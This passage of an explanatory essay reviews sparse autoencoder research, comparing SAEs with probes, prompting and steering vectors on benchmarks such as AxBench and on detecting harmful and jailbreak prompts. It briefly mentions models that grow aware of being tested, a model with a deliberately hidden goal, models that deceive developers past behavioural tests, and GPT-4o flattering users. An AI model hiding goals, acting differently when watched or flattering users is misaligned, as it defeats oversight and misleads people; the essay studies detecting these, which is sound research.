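The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. To make the task harder, some texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense. For steering, GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which a low rating reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero.

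| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking the model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light retraining of the model) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
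| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

SAEs did worse than a simple subtraction at both detection and steering. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, bad labels explain much of the poor detection result. When they used the examples to find the best feature instead of relying on its label, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did about as well at detection without looking inside the model, and choosing the feature more carefully did not improve steering.

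Results for steering vectors are also mixed. The vector made by subtraction beat the SAE feature on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, but its score was only about a quarter of prompting's. The probe was one of the best methods for detecting a concept but one of the worst for steering towards it, so a direction that detects a concept may not be the one that changes the model's behaviour.

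Prompting has an obvious advantage over steering because companies train chat models to do what people ask. If someone wants a model to write about baseball, they can just say so. Steering is more useful when asking doesn't work. For example, telling a model that it is not being tested may make it more suspicious.

### A reply on behalf of SAEs

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench treated SAEs unfairly. They looked for better features and labels using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its subjects. If a feature was active mostly in posts tagged "baseball", they gave it that label. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, removed features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and chose the 50 best matches per forum. They then searched for the best steering strength for each.

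In several forums, the chosen features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. This was several times better than SAEs had done before, but still worse than prompting. Features chosen this way also beat randomly chosen ones when both kept their old Neuronpedia labels, so easier labels don't fully explain the improvement.

But the comparison with LoRA is weaker than it appears. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA scores from AxBench, which tested it on different concepts at different layers. Prompting also did better on the new labels than on the old ones, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. LoRA might have improved too if they had retrained it on the new concepts.

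Because Jørgensen and Hansen selected their features, they also tested something different from AxBench, which tested whether a feature has the effect its label describes. They showed that a large dictionary contains some features that steer well, and that labelled text can help to find them. The concept someone needs to steer a model towards may not be among the 50 best matches. They would also need labelled text, even though avoiding labels was one of the main attractions of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend the method for products. They call steering with features "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and think its main value is in showing what a feature does.

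### Probes for harmful requests

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect users with harmful intentions, a task much closer to safety. They expected SAEs to have an advantage when prompts changed, because an ordinary probe can use any pattern in thousands of numbers, including accidental ones. A probe that used only a few meaningful SAE features might avoid relying on those accidental patterns.

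The team trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the harmful prompts used jailbreaks, which are tricks to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The test included jailbreaks that were not in the training data, as well as harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a harmful text.

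The ordinary probe had a nearly perfect score on the new prompts, above 0.999. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the dictionary had lost information. The team trained ordinary probes on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals. With the Gemma Scope dictionaries, this reduced the score by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones.

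The ordinary probe was so close to perfect that the task could not have shown a large advantage for SAEs. The team also admits that it no longer knows whether even an ideal SAE should beat a probe on this task. "Harmful intent" might be a loose mixture of many concepts the model uses, rather than one of them, and a probe can combine many concepts while a handful of SAE features can't. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to download an SAE and find a ready-made detector in it.

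SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. Early on, a feature that responded to question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team then cleaned the data, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well, so the final comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

Other researchers had found that SAEs could expose such flaws, but an SAE wasn't always necessary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simple baselines, for instance by reading the texts that a probe responds to most strongly. They also found that SAE probes rarely beat baseline probes across many datasets. In a post about this research, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team describes its results as "substantially more negative" than those it had posted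 a few months earlier.

### Why Google DeepMind moved on

Smith and colleagues write that their probing results alone would not have been enough to change the team's direction. Other groups had reported similar failures in steering and in removing dangerous knowledge from models, and the few clear successes were mostly in niche or contrived settings, such as stopping a model from writing one kind of code. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks where they beat the alternatives shouldn't be so hard to find. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring strange behaviour, but no longer thought they would transform the field. It speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in them.

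In December 2025, Google DeepMind reached much the same judgement. It called SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. For researchers who already know what they want to study, it recommended collecting examples and using a simpler method. It said SAEs had not seemed "useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment".

Researchers spent years developing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for tasks such as suppressing a model's awareness of being tested. In the main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAEs did no better than a steering vector made from one pair of prompts.

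One success on one model doesn't show how often such vectors work. The team was sure that better methods than steering existed, and thought the way to find them was to keep trying methods on tasks like this.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

AxBench and the harmful-intent experiment both began with a known concept and labelled examples, which suits probes and steering vectors. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden goal, but doesn't know what it is, can't collect examples of it. An SAE should be most useful in this case, because it produces candidates without anyone having to specify the goal first.

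Google DeepMind accepts that SAEs have led to discoveries. They helped investigators extract the goal that Marks and colleagues had hidden in a model. They also revealed that models have internal representations of which people and things they know facts about, and that a model can plan ahead without writing the plan down. Even in the hidden-goal audit, though, semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good baseline. Discovery is also harder to score than steering, because nobody can list in advance the surprises a method should find. SAEs may therefore be better than the benchmarks suggest, but this can't explain every poor result.

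Circuit tracing gives SAEs and their relatives another use, and Garriga-Alonso explains how it can allow for their errors. In the recipe example from earlier, training with a penalty pulled the strengths for French and food down to about 1.8 and 2.8. The dictionary then rebuilds (2, 5, 3) as (1.8, 4.6, 2.8), leaving an error of (0.2, 0.4, 0.2). A researcher tracing how the model reached its answer can include that error as a separate part of the diagram. If the error matters a lot, the dictionary has missed something important, but if it hardly matters, the features probably give a decent account of this particular answer. Anthropic used this approach to investigate many circuits in its own models.

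An imperfect dictionary can therefore still give a useful explanation. Garriga-Alonso says SAEs still explain only about 80% of the variance in activations, and that many of their features make no sense. But he thinks they are the best attempt so far to break a model's thinking into concepts, which he considers the only way to understand it fully. He wants engineers to try many more designs, including some that don't assume concepts are straight lines.

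Someone who shares his goal has a good reason to keep working on SAEs even if they lose every practical comparison today, but someone who mainly wants a better monitor for next year's models doesn't. Google DeepMind would judge even the ambitious research by how well it does on practical tasks, because it doubts that reconstruction error shows whether full understanding is getting closer.

### What has reached safety

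Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who co-wrote AxBench, defends interpretability as a whole in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). Potts recalls that researchers once dismissed neural networks as a dead end, and that reinforcement learning went very quickly from unfashionable to dominant in 2022. Potts also lists cases where studying a network's insides led to better networks. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new way of visualising an image classifier to design one that beat the best of its time.

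On safety, Potts concedes much more: "I still don't have a success story to point to here." Potts's example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that began flattering its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a responsible circuit or detected the problem early from the model's activations. If Potts had to stake a livelihood on judging whether a model was safe, Potts would put most of the near-term effort into attacking it and watching what it did, but would also invest seriously in interpretability over the long term, for when such tests stop working.

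Google DeepMind's account of Sonnet 4.5 appeared four months later and describes almost exactly that situation, in which a steering vector partly repaired behavioural tests that had stopped working. Potts might now have a success story, though the repair required little understanding of how the model worked.

Newer methods, such as natural language autoencoders, will need the same kinds of tests. Heap and colleagues' comparison with scrambled models would be a natural place to start. If a method produced equally confident descriptions of a scrambled model's internal states and a real one's, users would have little reason to trust it.

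In their survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They want to look inside models mainly because they think ordinary behavioural tests can miss a model that deceives its developers. But they say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods can catch the failures those tests miss. They present the field as one approach among several, and they say its risks include false confidence from wrong explanations and the diversion of resources from other work. They also released notebooks that reproduce important findings, so readers can begin an experiment the same afternoon.

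### A poor result and a poor bet

SAEs did worse than their supporters hoped, but that doesn't settle whether too many people worked on them. Suppose that in 2023 they had a 10% chance of being transformative, which would have been worth 1,000 units of useful work, and that 20 researchers had a 90% chance of establishing whether they were. The expected value of those researchers' work was

0.10 × 0.90 × 1,000 = 90 units,

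or 4.5 each. Now suppose that 80 more people joined and raised the 90% to 99%. They added 9 units between them, or about 0.11 each. If each could have produced 1 unit on another topic, the first 20 chose well and the other 80 didn't. That would be true whether or not SAEs eventually worked.

Nobody knows the real numbers, but Google DeepMind's judgement fits this pattern. Its researchers don't regret that people tried SAEs, and they still want some people to keep working on them. But they think the size of the investment made sense only while SAEs had a good chance of transforming the rest of interpretability.

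Researchers are easier to fault for how long they took to check. Two teams published the papers that started the surge in 2023, but AxBench did not appear until January 2025. Its examples cost almost nothing, and averaging activations and subtracting was not a new idea. Google DeepMind says relying on the reconstruction score made its own progress much slower than it could have been. Researchers could measure that score quickly and keep publishing improvements on it, which may have made a harder test seem less urgent.

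Outsiders had a better excuse than the companies for not running a large comparison sooner, since they could not easily do it until others released good dictionaries with labels. Gemma Scope came out only in August 2024. AxBench followed about five months later, using Gemma Scope's dictionaries and Neuronpedia's labels. The free tools that helped spread SAEs thus also helped other people find the method's weaknesses, as Lin and Bloom had hoped.

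Later tests were also cheap to run. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one graphics card, using an open-source library. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their reply on a gaming card, though they used a more powerful one for some forums. A count of papers by topic would include all of these as SAE research, so some of the apparent crowding may be researchers checking whether a popular method deserves its popularity, although the field needs only so many of these checks.

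The tests also suggest that cheap methods can be good ones. Probes and subtracted steering vectors had always been cheap. Probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests, and subtracted steering vectors beat them at changing how Sonnet 4.5 behaved in tests. SAEs were expensive to train, and newcomers could use them cheaply only because Google and others had paid for the training. If free SAEs drew people away from simpler methods, the harm came from subsidising one technique before anyone had compared it properly with the alternatives.

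It is much less clear how far this evidence extends beyond SAEs. When Google DeepMind's team reduced its work on them, it turned to nearby projects, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models trained to deceive. The team's experience is decent evidence that SAEs were crowded compared with other interpretability work, but none of these experiments measured what the same people would have achieved in AI control or scalable oversight.
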